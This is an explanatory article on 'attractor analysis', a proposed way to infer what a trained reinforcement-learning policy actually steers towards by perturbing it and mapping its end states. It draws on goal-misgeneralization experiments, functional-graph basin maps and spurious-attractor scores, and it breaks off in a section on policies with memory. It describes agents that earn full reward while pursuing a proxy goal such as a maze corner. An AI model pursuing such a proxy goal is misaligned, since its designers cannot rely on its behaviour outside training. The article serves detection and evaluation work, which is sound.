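# Attractor analysis: finding out what a trained reinforcement-learning policy pursues by perturbing it

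## Why a policy's goal may differ from its reward, and how end states could reveal it

Attractor analysis is a proposed method for finding out what a reinforcement-learning system steers towards after training. An investigator starts the system in many situations, or knocks it off course while it runs, and records where it ends up. If it keeps reaching the same kind of state, this is evidence about its goal. Such a method is needed because developers choose a system's reward but do not directly choose its goal, and a system can earn full reward in training while steering towards something else.

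No published study appears to carry out the whole procedure. Its parts come from the mathematics of dynamical systems, experiments on agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal, inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from observed behaviour) and attempts to measure how goal-directed a system is.

### Policies, rewards and training

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a screen, and takes an action, such as a move to the left. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. During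 training, an algorithm lets the agent act and adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The training objective is the reward that this process increases.

Developers commonly freeze a policy's parameters when training ends. The policy then takes in observations and puts out actions, and nobody needs to compute a reward. Training has left it with a set of responses that earned reward in the training conditions, not a copy of the reward. The policy's effective goal is the outcome that these responses in fact steer towards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they call the reward the intended objective and what the agent appears to optimise the behavioral objective.

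### Why reward does not fix the goal

Suppose a simulated mouse learns to run through mazes and earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese. The walls differ from one maze to the next, so the mouse cannot rely on a memorised route, but the cheese is always in the upper right corner. After enough training, the mouse runs quickly to the cheese, even in new mazes.

This behaviour is equally consistent with the mouse heading for the cheese and with it heading for the upper right corner. Let R be a reward given when the mouse reaches the cheese, and R′ a reward given when it reaches the corner. In every training maze, the two would be given at the same moments, so any policy collects the same total under either reward, and the algorithm makes the same adjustments. A developer who wants the cheese and specifies R may therefore get a policy that heads for the corner, and neither more training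 in the same kind of maze nor a higher score would rule this out. A policy that heads for the corner until the cheese is close and then turns towards the cheese would also receive the same reward.

Something other than the reward must then determine which of the equally rewarded policies training produces. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. They expect training to favour a proxy, a stand-in for the intended objective, when the proxy depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. They compare this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. A corner that never moves is plausibly easier to learn than the appearance of a piece of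 cheese, though that is a guess about one kind of network.

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that this kind of error requires. The training environments must vary enough to teach skills that carry over to new ones, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but diverge from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet. If the first fails, the mouse blunders about when the maze changes, which is a failure of capability. If both hold, the mouse may still navigate well but go to the wrong place, which is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes of this kind, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still ran to the corner.

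### Attractors, basins and two ways to disturb a system

An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that a system enters and then stays in. A ball released inside a bowl rocks back and forth and comes to rest at the bottom, which is an attractor made up of a single state. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, so the temperature settles into a small, regular swing around the setting, which is an attractor made up of a cycle. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system ends up there. For the ball, the basin is the inside of the bowl, and a ball that starts beyond the rim ends up on the floor instead.

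To apply these terms to a policy, one has to take it together with its environment. A policy alone is a list of responses and has no end states. Policy and environment together form a closed-loop system, in which each state determines the next one or, where chance plays a part, the probabilities of the next one. For the mouse, a state consists of the layout of the walls, the position of the cheese and the position of the mouse. Let π(s) be the action that the policy takes in state s, and let T(s, a) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. If chance plays no part, then

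F(s) = T(s, π(s))

gives the one state that comes after s. The function F is the successor map. A run of the system is the sequence s, F(s), F(F(s)) and so on. A state that F sends to itself is an attractor, and so is a loop of states that F sends round in a circle. Where reaching a target ends the trial, the usual device is to treat the final state as its own successor.

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, drew such maps as diagrams with an arrow from each state to its successor. He compared them to a map of a country's water drainage, on which one can follow the flow from any point to the region where a drop of water will finally arrive. In one diagram of sixteen states, three lead to a single state of rest (counting that state itself), six lead into a cycle of two states, and seven lead into a cycle of three. Every state must lead to a state of rest or a cycle, because a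 run through finitely many states eventually returns to one it has already visited and repeats from there. No state can belong to two basins, because only one arrow leaves it.

The definition of an attractor doesn't require the policy to succeed. If the mouse runs into a dead end and pushes against the wall forever, that dead end is an attractor too. An attractor that is not the designer's intended goal is called a spurious attractor. If the designer wants the mouse to find the cheese, an empty corner and a dead end are both spurious, but they call for different explanations. The policy seems to target the corner and reach it skillfully, whereas it seems to get stuck in the dead end because it lacks the skill to get out.

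There are two ways to disturb such a system, and they yield different information. A state perturbation moves the agent to another state but leaves the environment's layout and rules fixed, as when someone pushes the ball up the side of the bowl or lifts the mouse into another square of the same maze. An environment change alters the layout, the objects or the rules, for instance by moving the cheese or opening a wall. State perturbations show how wide a basin is. But as long as the cheese lies in the corner, they cannot show whether the mouse is heading for the cheese or for the corner, because it reaches both at once. The thermostat has the same ambiguity. If someone opens a window for a minute, the room returns to its set temperature, which may suggest that the system regulates the temperature of the room. But if someone puts a warm lamp beside the sensor, the room grows cold while the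 sensor stays near its setting, which shows that the system regulates the temperature at the sensor.

### From purposeful machines to optimizing systems

The idea that a system's goal can be recognised by what it returns to is older than reinforcement learning. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. That work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an essay that was, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The essay calls behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that homes in on its target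 meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement has no final condition, even though its maker had a purpose. The clock example shows that what a designer had in mind is distinct from what a mechanism moves towards. The essay also ties purpose to negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague, but kept the concept because they found it useful.

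In 1950 the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff gave a more exact account of reaching the same end despite disturbance. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, restate it with a hunter who shoots at a passing pheasant. The bird may come at one angle or another, and the wind and the light vary. For each disturbance d, let ρ(d) be the response of the regulator (here, what happens in the hunter's brain), φ(d) the behaviour of everything else, and ψ the function that combines the two into an outcome. With G for the set of good outcomes, regulation succeeds if

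ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) ∈ G for every disturbance d.

This test requires knowing G in advance. Attractor analysis instead tries to infer G from known disturbances and outcomes.

Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the philosopher Ernest Nagel later reduced this tradition to two properties. A goal-directed system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and it stays on course when disturbed by compensating internally. Nagel added a further condition, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure, to avoid counting a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl as goal-directed.

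Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any point in a broad basin towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even when perturbed on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the program still arrives at the same answer. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water doesn't qualify either, because the set of states in which the water stays inside is no smaller than the set from which it started. A ball in a valley qualifies, but only weakly, since a barrier on the slope is enough to stop it. If a robot is added whose task is to bring the ball to the bottom, the ball can get past the barrier too. Flint considers the difference between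 these two cases one of degree, a position that has drawn objections.

### The proposal

To apply this idea to a trained policy, an analyst runs the policy from many starting states, perturbs it along the way, and records the state or cycle in which the system settles each time. The analyst then changes the environment and repeats the process. The last step is to look for a description of the end states that holds through all the changes, and the analyst treats that description as the policy's effective goal.

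"Description" needs a precise meaning here, because a bare list of end states will not do. Coordinates on a grid mean little once the maze has changed. A description g is a rule that picks out, for each environment e, a set of states g(e). "The square with the cheese" is such a rule, and so is "the upper right corner". Let A(e, s) be the end state, or the cycle of end states, that the system reaches from starting state s in environment e. The description g survives if A(e, s) lies within g(e) in every test. For the mouse, three simple tests are enough to separate three rival descriptions:

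| Test | If the goal is the cheese | If the goal is the upper right corner | If the goal is the particular square where the cheese lay in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the mouse, leave the cheese in the corner | Corner | Corner | Corner |
| Move the cheese to the lower left | Lower left | Upper right | Upper right |
| Extend the maze upwards and to the right, leave the cheese where it was | Old corner | New corner | Old corner |

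The candidate goals are the cheese, the corner of the maze, and a fixed square. The first test, a state perturbation, does not distinguish between any of them. The second rules out either the cheese or both of the other goals. Only the third distinguishes the corner from the fixed square, but on its own it could not distinguish the fixed square from the cheese.

A description of a policy's target can survive every test and still be uninformative, as "somewhere in the maze" would be. This is why the proposal includes Flint's requirement that the target set be small compared with the basin. Of the descriptions that survive, the informative ones pick out few states and could easily have failed. Requiring a description to survive every test is also too strict for a policy of limited skill, which will sometimes get stuck on the way to a target it usually reaches. In practice, an investigator has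 to allow for some failures and state how many.

The procedure also assumes that a policy pursuing its goal will settle in an end state. Flint mentions a person working to make money, for whom a higher bank balance is always further progress and there is no final state. Langosco and colleagues likewise use "goal" for goal-directed behaviour in general, not only for goal states. If a policy pursues ever more of something, the records may show a trend instead of the end point the method looks for.

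### What makes it attractive, and where it may fail

Attractor analysis is appealing largely because the investigator needs no access to the network's parameters and no theory of how the network encodes a target. Rosenblueth and colleagues set aside an object's inner structure and studied only how its outputs relate to its inputs, and attractor analysis treats a neural network the same way. The investigator does need enough control over the environment to place the agent where she likes and rearrange the objects around it.

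The method also does not require the policy to search or plan. One mouse might work out a route before it moves, and another might follow a fixed table of turns. If both end in the corner from every starting square and in every altered maze, they have the same effective goal as far as these tests can show. Flint makes a similar point about a tree, which grows back towards its full size after losing a branch, although no separate part of it does the optimizing. The method is therefore convenient for trained networks, because it is often harder to establish whether a network plans than where it ends up.

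However, even after testing a policy in a thousand mazes, an investigator can discard only the descriptions of its goal that failed in at least one of them. She can't rule out a description that differs from her preferred one only in mazes she never built. How much the tests exclude depends on which alternatives she considered and whether those alternatives predict different behaviour in the mazes she tested.

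An end state may also look like a target when the policy isn't pursuing it. If all the corridors of a maze slope down to one room, a mouse that moves at random will finish there as reliably as a mouse that heads for it. The end states then mostly reflect the shape of the maze, not the mouse's goal. The marble in the bowl poses the same problem, and Nagel's extra condition was an early attempt to deal with it.

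Finally, a policy's attractors can change with its environment. It may head for the corner in small mazes and for the cheese in large ones, or switch targets when a cue appears that was absent from all the tests. Each end state would be stable under the conditions in which the investigator found it, but a description that fits all of them could still wrongly predict where the policy will go in a new maze.

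## Mapping every end state in a small environment

If an environment is small enough, an investigator can find every attractor of a policy exactly. This works when the environment has finitely many states, the environment and policy are both deterministic, and the policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. The successor map F is then a table with one row per state, and the table determines where the system ends up from any starting state.

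### From a table of successors to basins

The procedure has five steps.

1. List every state. While the layout of a maze stays fixed, a state is just the position of the mouse. If the maze also contains a box that the mouse can push, each state must record the position of the box too, and the list grows many times longer. When it grows too long to write out, an investigator has to estimate the attractors from a sample of runs.
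2. For each state s, feed the policy the observation that belongs to s, take the action it puts out, and write down the state F(s) that follows.
3. Pick a state that has no label yet and follow the table from it, noting each state on the way. Stop on reaching a state that is already on this path or one that has a label from an earlier path.
4. If the path has run into itself, the states from the first visit up to the repeat form a new cycle. Give that cycle a new label, and give the same label to every state on the path. If the path has run into a labelled state instead, copy that label to every state on the path.
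5. Return to step 3 until every state has a label.

The cycles are the attractors (a state that leads to itself counts as a cycle of length one), and the states that share a label make up one basin. Step 3 always ends within n moves in a world of n states, because every path through finitely many states eventually enters a cycle.

The procedure queries the policy once per state, so the work grows in proportion to the number of states. Mathematicians call a diagram with exactly one arrow out of each state a functional graph, and Ashby's diagrams were functional graphs. The finished labels also predict the result of every possible state perturbation. If someone moves the agent to state s′ during a run, the run will end in the attractor that s′ is labeled with.

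Where chance plays a part, each state has several outgoing arrows, each with a probability, and runs from the same start may reach different attractors. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a tool that builds this graph for a trained policy and computes exact probabilities from it, such as a simulated patient's chance of survival. The tool includes only the states that the policy can reach from its normal start, which keeps the graph small but would leave out any end state reached only after a disturbance.

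### A corridor of six cells

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of six cells, numbered from left to right, and its designer wants it to reach cell 3. Its successor map is:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next cell | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

The path from cell 1 runs 1, 2, 3, 3, so cell 3 is an attractor, and cells 1, 2 and 3 get its label. Cell 4 leads to cell 3 and takes the same label. The path from cell 5 runs 5, 6, 5, which is a second cycle. The attractors are {3}, with a basin of 4/6 of the states, and {5, 6}, with a basin of 2/6.

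One number can express how far the states are divided among different basins. If p is the share of states in a basin, the fragmentation is one minus the sum of p² over all basins. For the corridor this gives

1 − (4/6)² − (2/6)² = 4/9.

This is the probability that two starting states, drawn independently at random, end in different attractors. It is zero when every state leads to the same attractor.

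From a third of the states, the agent never reaches its target, cell 3. If it is pushed two cells to the right of the target, for example, it lands in cell 5 and then moves back and forth between cells 5 and 6 forever. An investigator who pushed it only one cell off the target might conclude that it always returns, because both neighbouring cells lead straight back to cell 3.

### Dash's maps of trained networks

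*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) applied this procedure to trained neural networks. The agents live on a square grid and move one cell up, down, left or right. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. At the start of each episode, the agent receives the coordinates of a goal cell. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching that cell and 0 otherwise. Such agents are called goal-conditioned because the goal is an input to the policy.

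The network takes four numbers, the agent's coordinates and the goal's, and passes them through two hidden layers of 128 units. It outputs a single value, V(s, g), which estimates the future reward from cell s when the goal is g, with later rewards counting slightly less. After training, the agent is greedy, meaning it always takes the move to the cell with the highest value, and a fixed rule breaks ties. Each goal g therefore has its own successor map, F_g, so one network trained on a 64-cell grid has 64 maps.

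Dash trained networks in five settings, with 500 episodes per network and 20 random seeds per setting. (A seed fixes the random choices in training, including the network's initial parameters.) The main setting is an open 8×8 grid in which every goal is equally likely. It uses temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each value towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next cell. One variant uses Monte Carlo learning, which adjusts values towards the reward the agent went on to collect in the episode. In another, goals are more often at the edge of the grid. The last two keep temporal-difference learning but use a 12×12 grid and an 8×8 grid with walls and a narrow passage. Together the five settings produced 7,760 maps.

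A single network can behave very differently for goals that lie close together, and an average success rate would hide these differences. In one network from the main setting, every start led to the goal when it was cell (3, 4). When the goal was (4, 3), which touches (3, 4) at a corner, a loop in the upper part of the grid captured most starts. When the goal was (7, 3), none of the adjacent cells led into it and no run reached it.

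For each map, Dash recorded the fragmentation and three further quantities:

- Success is the share of starting cells, leaving out the goal, from which the agent reaches the goal within a time limit. On the open 8×8 grid the limit is 16 steps, and opposite corners are 14 steps apart.
- Local goal support is the share of the goal's neighbouring cells from which the agent steps straight into the goal.
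- The competing basin is the largest share of cells that end in any one attractor other than the goal.

For cell 3 of the corridor, given enough time, success is 3/5, local goal support is 1 and the competing basin is 1/3.

If local goal support is zero, no run that starts elsewhere can reach the goal, because it would have to enter from a neighbouring cell and none of those leads there. Dash proves this for intended goals, but the argument holds for any cell or set of cells. An investigator who doesn't know what a policy steers towards can therefore rule out a cell by checking its four neighbours.

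Weak support is also a good predictor of failure, although there is no proof for that case. Dash counted a goal as failed if fewer than a quarter of the starts reached it, and predicted failure wherever local support was 0.5 or less. In the main setting, 92.1% of the goals predicted to fail did fail (precision), and 92.9% of the goals that failed had been predicted to fail (recall). About 52% of all goals failed, so the rule does much better than predicting failure every time. Predicting failure only at zero support produces no false alarms but catches just 17.1% of the failures. Some of the agreement between support and success is built in, because every successful run enters the goal through one of the cells used to calculate local support.

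Full support doesn't guarantee success. In the main setting, Dash found 34 cases in which all four neighbours of an interior goal led into it, but fewer than three quarters of the starts reached it. Success averaged 58.7%, and the largest competing basin held an average of 32.4% of the grid. Like the corridor, these cases have a well-supported goal and another attractor further away.

Dash then sorted all the maps into four regimes by fixed rules. In the table, the goal basin is the share of starting cells, including the goal itself, from which the policy ends at the goal.

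| Regime | Rule | Share of all maps | Share in the main setting | Mean success, all maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-dominant | Goal basin at least 0.75 | 17.4% | 34.1% | 94.4% |
| Competitor-dominated | Competing basin at least 0.5 and larger than the goal basin | 54.1% | 50.8% | 7.3% |
| Fragmented | Fragmentation at least 0.3, goal basin below 0.75, competing basin below 0.5 | 24.5% | 9.4% | 24.4% |
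| Partial or contested | All other maps | 4.0% | 5.8% | 55.4% |

The overall figures depend on how many maps come from each setting. The 12×12 grid supplies 37% of the maps because it has more goals, and 64.9% of its maps are competitor-dominated. Of the maps from Monte Carlo learning, only 5.7% are goal-dominant and 42.3% are fragmented. The thresholds for these categories are also a matter of judgement. Under them, the six-cell corridor counts as fragmented, although it has only two attractors and most of its cells lead to the goal.

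### When the investigator does not know the goal

Dash measures whether the agent reaches its intended cell, which is known in advance. Attractor analysis has to work without that knowledge, which affects how to draw the map.

Dash makes the goal absorbing by setting F_g(g) = g, whatever the network would do in that cell. This matches training, in which episodes end at the goal. But it also puts an attractor at the intended goal in all 7,760 maps, including those where no other cell leads there.

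Treating the goal cell as absorbing, so that a run ends on reaching it, can make a policy look as if it pursues a goal that it merely passes. Suppose the goal is cell 3 of the six-cell corridor and a policy moves right in every cell. If cell 3 is absorbing, runs from cells 1, 2 and 3 end there and runs from cells 4, 5 and 6 end against the right-hand wall, so half the corridor appears to belong to the goal's basin. If runs continue past cell 3, runs from all six cells end at the wall.

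An investigator looking for an unknown goal should therefore let the policy keep acting after it reaches the intended one. But the policy never had to act there during training, so its move from that cell may be arbitrary. This hardly matters if every neighbouring cell leads back to the goal. Otherwise, the arbitrary move can carry the agent into another basin, and every start that would have ended at the goal then ends somewhere else. It is safer to compute the map both with and without stopping at the intended goal, and to report where the two maps differ.

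The available actions also limit the possible end states. Dash's agents have no "stay" action, so an unmodified policy can stand still only by pushing against a wall. Anywhere else it must keep moving, and the best it can do is circle close to its target. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour of the agent's cell, so any loop has an even number of cells.

In the six-cell example, suppose the agent can only move left or right and cell 3 is no longer absorbing. From cell 3, the agent must now step to cell 2 or cell 4, and it then comes straight back. If it steps to cell 4, the attractor is {3, 4} and its basin is still cells 1 to 4. Like {5, 6}, this attractor is a pair of cells that the agent moves back and forth between. On Dash's map, cell 3 looked like an arrival and {5, 6} like a failure because of the convention that cell 3 was absorbing.

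The target must then be a set of states. "Cell 3" doesn't accurately describe where runs from cells 1 to 4 end, because the agent spends half its time in cell 4. "Within one cell of cell 3" is accurate, but so is "within one cell of cell 4", and this map gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Large basins and weak training

In Dash's competitor-dominated maps, the largest competing basin covers 73.3% of the grid on average. This suggests but does not establish that these networks have an effective goal of their own and that the maps show where it is.

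The size of a basin is weak evidence that the policy pursues the end state it leads to, because chance alone can send most states to the same cycle. *Large Components and Trees of Random Mappings* (Mutafchiev and Finch, 2025) cites a known result that if each state's successor is drawn at random from all the states, the largest basin in a large map holds about 76% of the states on average.

An agent on a grid, however, can't jump to a random cell. If the policy picks one of the four directions at random for each cell of an open 8×8 grid and then keeps to it, the expected number of attractors is about 15. On average, there are 8 cells where the agent pushes against a wall and 7 pairs of adjacent cells that send it back and forth, while longer loops are rare. A typical basin would hold only a handful of cells, so a basin that covers most of the grid needs an explanation.

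The explanation may simply be an inaccurate set of values. If a network gives cells 1 to 6 of the corridor the values 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, a greedy agent that stops at cell 3 follows exactly the arrows of the six-cell example. From cell 5 it prefers cell 6 (0.5) to cell 4 (0.3), and from cell 6 it prefers cell 5 (0.6) to staying against the wall. Cell 5 is a false peak, a cell that is not the goal but has a higher value than the cells next to it.

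All the spurious attractors of such an agent involve false peaks. At each step of a loop, the cell ahead must have at least as high a value as the cell behind, since the agent could have stepped back instead. This can hold all the way round only if every second cell has the same value. If no two cells have exactly equal values, the loop can only be a pair of adjacent cells, and the one with the higher value is a false peak. A cell where the agent pushes against a wall must be a peak too. A network's values usually change gradually from one cell to the next, so there will probably be few peaks, each with a large basin, even if the network has learned very little. An untrained network of the same shape would therefore be a fairer baseline than random arrows.

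Bagatella and Martius (2023) proved in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* that correct values have no false peaks when an agent earns its reward for being at the goal and the episode ends there. In a deterministic environment, the correct value of any other cell with a route to the goal is the value of the best next cell multiplied by a discount factor below one, so that next cell must have a higher value. In their experiments with learned values, a false peak trapped an agent in the corner of a simulated maze. They also showed that an agent that plans several steps ahead can get past a false peak if a better state is within its planning range. The same network can therefore have different attractors depending on how the agent turns values into actions.

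Dash's networks may well have errors of this kind. Mean success in the main setting was only 0.44, and success ranged from 0.26 to 0.67 across networks that differed only in their random seed. With 500 episodes and 64 possible goals, a network practised each goal about eight times, or fewer than four times on the 12×12 grid. Choosing edge goals more often raised mean success only to 0.46. Sparse rewards make the problem worse, because most early episodes end without any reward. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) hypothesizes that on long tasks with sparse rewards, estimated values often fall along the route to the goal when they should rise, and that this leads to poor policies.

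Training may also leave the value of the goal cell untrained. Episodes end when the agent reaches the goal, and none begins there, so if Dash's code follows the paper's description, no update adjusts a cell's value while that cell is the goal. But an agent next to the goal enters it only if the network gives that cell a higher value than the other cells within reach. Weak local support could therefore come from a bad estimate for a single cell, even if the network's other values are accurate.

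Many of the spurious attractors in Dash's maps may thus be due to short training. A simple check would be to train the same networks for longer and map them again. If a competing attractor shrinks or moves as success improves, it was probably an estimation error. If it stays in the same place and appears across seeds, it is a better candidate for an effective goal, though other tests would be needed to tell a goal from a lasting lack of skill.

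## Estimating end states in continuous environments and for policies with memory

A pendulum's angle and speed can take any value within a range, so no table can hold all its states. In continuous environments like this one, and in finite ones too large to list, an investigator has to estimate the attractors from a sample. She picks starting states spread over the region of interest, runs the policy from each for a fixed number of steps K, and plots where the runs finish. End states appear as clusters of finishing points. The share of starts that finish in a cluster estimates the size of its basin, although the sample may miss a small basin.

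In a continuous environment, a run may never repeat a state exactly. For example, an agent that halves its distance to a target at every step never reaches it. The investigator therefore needs to choose a small tolerance and count a run as settled if it stays within that distance of one point or keeps returning to within it. Plotting the last few dozen states of each run, instead of only the last one, helps to tell a point of rest from a cycle.

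The number of steps, K, matters more than the tolerance. Suppose a mouse starts somewhere in a room of 20 by 20 cells, leaves by a door in the middle of one wall, and walks down a passage of 30 cells to cheese in the cell beyond. After 30 steps, the runs from all 400 starting cells are in the passage, up to 20 of them in the same cell, and none has reached the cheese. In a plot made at this point, the passage would look like the mouse's goal. After 60 steps, all 400 runs are at the cheese. One check is to double K and see whether the cluster of end states moves. Another is to restart the policy from the cluster and see whether it stays there.

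### How fast neighbouring runs separate

Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, combine a plot of this kind with the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly neighbouring runs move apart. They use both to check whether a policy is safe and reliably reaches a known goal, but the exponent does not depend on the goal.

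Let Φ(s) = F^K(s) be the state that the closed-loop system reaches K steps after s, where F is the successor map. The derivation has four steps.

1. Start one run at s and another at s + v, where v is a very small displacement. After K steps the two runs are approximately Jv apart. Here J is the Jacobian of Φ at s, a matrix whose entries give the change in each final variable per unit of change in each initial variable.
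2. The squared length of Jv is vᵀJᵀJv. The matrix C = JᵀJ therefore contains all the information about stretching and leaves out rotation, which doesn't affect distance.
3. Among all displacements of length one, the greatest squared length is the largest eigenvalue of C, written λmax(C). Its square root is the largest factor by which a small displacement can grow.
4. Growth multiplies from step to step, so taking the logarithm and dividing by K gives an average rate per step:

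σ(s, K) = (1/K) ln √λmax(C).

Some neighbouring runs separate if σ is positive, and all of them draw together if it is negative. Φ has no formula when the policy is a neural network in a simulator, so Nasir and Zenati estimate J from simulated runs. They run the policy from s and from a neighbouring point along each axis, then divide the differences between the final states by the initial spacing.

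A one-dimensional example shows how the exponent σ locates the boundary between basins. An agent on a line moves halfway towards the nearer of two points, 0 and 10, at every step, and K is 5. Runs from 2.0 and 2.2 both approach 0, and the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 32, so σ is −0.69. Runs from 4.9 and 5.1 approach 0 and 10 respectively, and the gap between them grows from 0.2 to about 9.7, so σ is about 0.78. Along the line, σ peaks at 5, the boundary between the two basins. In two dimensions, such boundaries appear as ridges in a plot of σ.

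The height of the peak depends partly on how far apart the investigator places the starting states. With starts at 4.99 and 5.01, the same calculation gives about 1.24, although the agent and its two end states have not changed. A ridge also doesn't always separate two basins. If some runs pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, then meet again behind it, σ will be high in front of the obstacle when K is small, even though every run ends in the same place. Nasir and Zenati interpret ridges beside obstacles as safety barriers that the policy has learned. For finding a goal, a ridge is better treated as a sign of where to place more starting states.

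### Scoring unintended end states

The exponent shows where runs part, not where they finish. Tracing attractors with the same tool would require running the system backwards, which is generally infeasible for a learned policy. Nasir and Zenati therefore simulate many runs from random starts and count how many finish in each small area. Let h(s) be the resulting density at s, G the designer's goal region, and h_goal the highest density inside G. They then look for local peaks of h outside G and keep those at least α times as high as h_goal, where α is a threshold between 0 and 1. The Aggregated Spurious Attractor Strength is the total height of these peaks relative to the goal:

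ASAS = Σ h(p) / h_goal, summed over the peaks p that were kept.

It is infinite if no run finishes at the goal. A score above 1 means that the unintended peaks together outweigh the goal.

ASAS has the weakness of the mouse in the passage, since a busy route produces peaks too. The Temporally-Aware Spurious Attractor Strength corrects for this with new runs that start from each peak. If E(p) is the share of these runs that reach the goal within a time limit, then

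TASAS = Σ h(p) · (1 − E(p)) / h_goal.

A peak from which every new run reaches the goal drops out, and a peak from which none does keeps its full weight.

Nasir and Zenati tested the scores on agents trained in three grid worlds and on published policies that others had trained for standard control problems. In one grid, the agent must get around a U-shaped wall, so its route can't always bring it closer to the goal.

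| Policy | ASAS | TASAS |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped trap, untrained | 82.5876 | 82.5876 |
| U-shaped trap, 150 training episodes | 1.2938 | 1.2938 |
| U-shaped trap, 750 episodes | 1.9835 | 1.9835 |
| U-shaped trap, 1,200 episodes | 1.2258 | 0.0727 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 0 |
| LunarLander | 3.9038 | 3.9038 |

Judged by ASAS alone, unintended end states still outweigh the goal after 1,200 episodes in the U-shaped trap. TASAS shows that about 94% of their weight lies on peaks from which the agent goes on to the goal. At 150 and 750 episodes the two scores are equal, so no run from any of the peaks reached the goal in time. Between 750 and 1,200 episodes, the peaks shrank only moderately, but the agent's behavior after reaching them changed almost completely.

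The scores are ratios, so they become very large when few runs reach the goal, as with the untrained agent, and are then a poor measure of how strong any one unintended attractor is. The agents always take the action they rate highest, so in a deterministic world all runs from the same state are identical, and E(p) can only be 0 or 1. Starting the new runs from slightly different states around the peak would be more informative. The algorithm also stops a run as soon as it touches the goal, so it has the same drawback as Dash's absorbing goal cells.

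### A pendulum and a lander

In the Pendulum task, the policy has to swing a pendulum up and balance it. The state has only two variables, angle and speed, so one plot can show every state. The runs ended in a single tight cluster at the upright position, and both scores were zero.

Nasir and Zenati also derived a guarantee for this policy. If σmax is the largest exponent in a convex region, then for any two starts a and b in the region

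‖Φ(a) − Φ(b)‖ ≤ exp(σmax · K) · ‖a − b‖.

Two runs therefore stay within ε of each other after K steps if they start less than ε · exp(−σmax · K) apart. For a circle of radius 1.60 around the upright position, the reported σmax is about 0.7158, with K = 20. The bound allows the gap to grow by a factor of about 1.65 million, so a final tolerance of 0.05 requires an initial disturbance of less than 3.0 × 10⁻⁸. A disturbance that small has no practical importance. The bound is so strict because it applies the worst stretching found anywhere in the circle to every pair of starts. The guarantee holds only if no point between the sampled ones has a higher exponent.

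The certificate also limits only how far apart two runs can be after 20 steps, which does not identify the policy's goal. Two runs that fall into the same trap would satisfy it just as well as two that reach the upright position. For attractor analysis, the plot of finishing points is the stronger evidence here.

LunarLander is a harder case, in which a simulated spacecraft should land on a pad. Its state has eight variables. Nasir and Zenati varied only the horizontal and vertical position and set the other six variables, including velocities and angle, to zero. Two large arms of high density drew runs away from the pad, and the score of 3.9038 on both measures means no new run from any of the peaks reached the pad. They conclude that the policy is demonstrably unsafe.

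That result covers a lander that starts upright and motionless in mid-air. It is weak evidence of how often the policy fails from states in an ordinary descent, when the craft is moving and usually tilted. A lander that starts at rest also soon picks up speed and leaves the slice, so two runs can finish at the same point of the plot with quite different velocities. A new run from that point needs values for the six missing variables, and setting them all to zero tests a state that the earlier runs may never have been in. A safer procedure would be to sample all eight variables, save the complete final state of each run, and use the two-dimensional plot only to display the results.

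### Recasting the scores for an unknown goal

Both scores require knowing the designer's goal. The goal determines which peaks count as spurious, and a run escapes only by reaching it. If a mouse heads for the corner when its designer wanted it to find the cheese, the corridor leading to the corner gets the same full weight as the corner, because runs from either never reach the cheese. High scores would then show that something is wrong but not where the mouse is going.

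One could recast them to measure whether runs stay in a place instead of whether they reach the goal. For each peak p, let N(p) be a small region around it, b(p) the share of all runs that finish in N(p), and r(p) the share of new runs started inside N(p) that are there again after another K steps. A resting place has an r(p) close to one, while a busy corridor has an r(p) close to zero even though its b(p) may be high. For a cycle, N(p) has to cover the whole loop, or r(p) will depend on where in the loop the count stops. The intended goal is then one candidate among others, ranked by the same two numbers.

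### Policies with memory

Many policies act on more than the current observation. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step from the new observation and their previous values. This hidden state is the policy's memory, and the same position can lead to different end states depending on its values.

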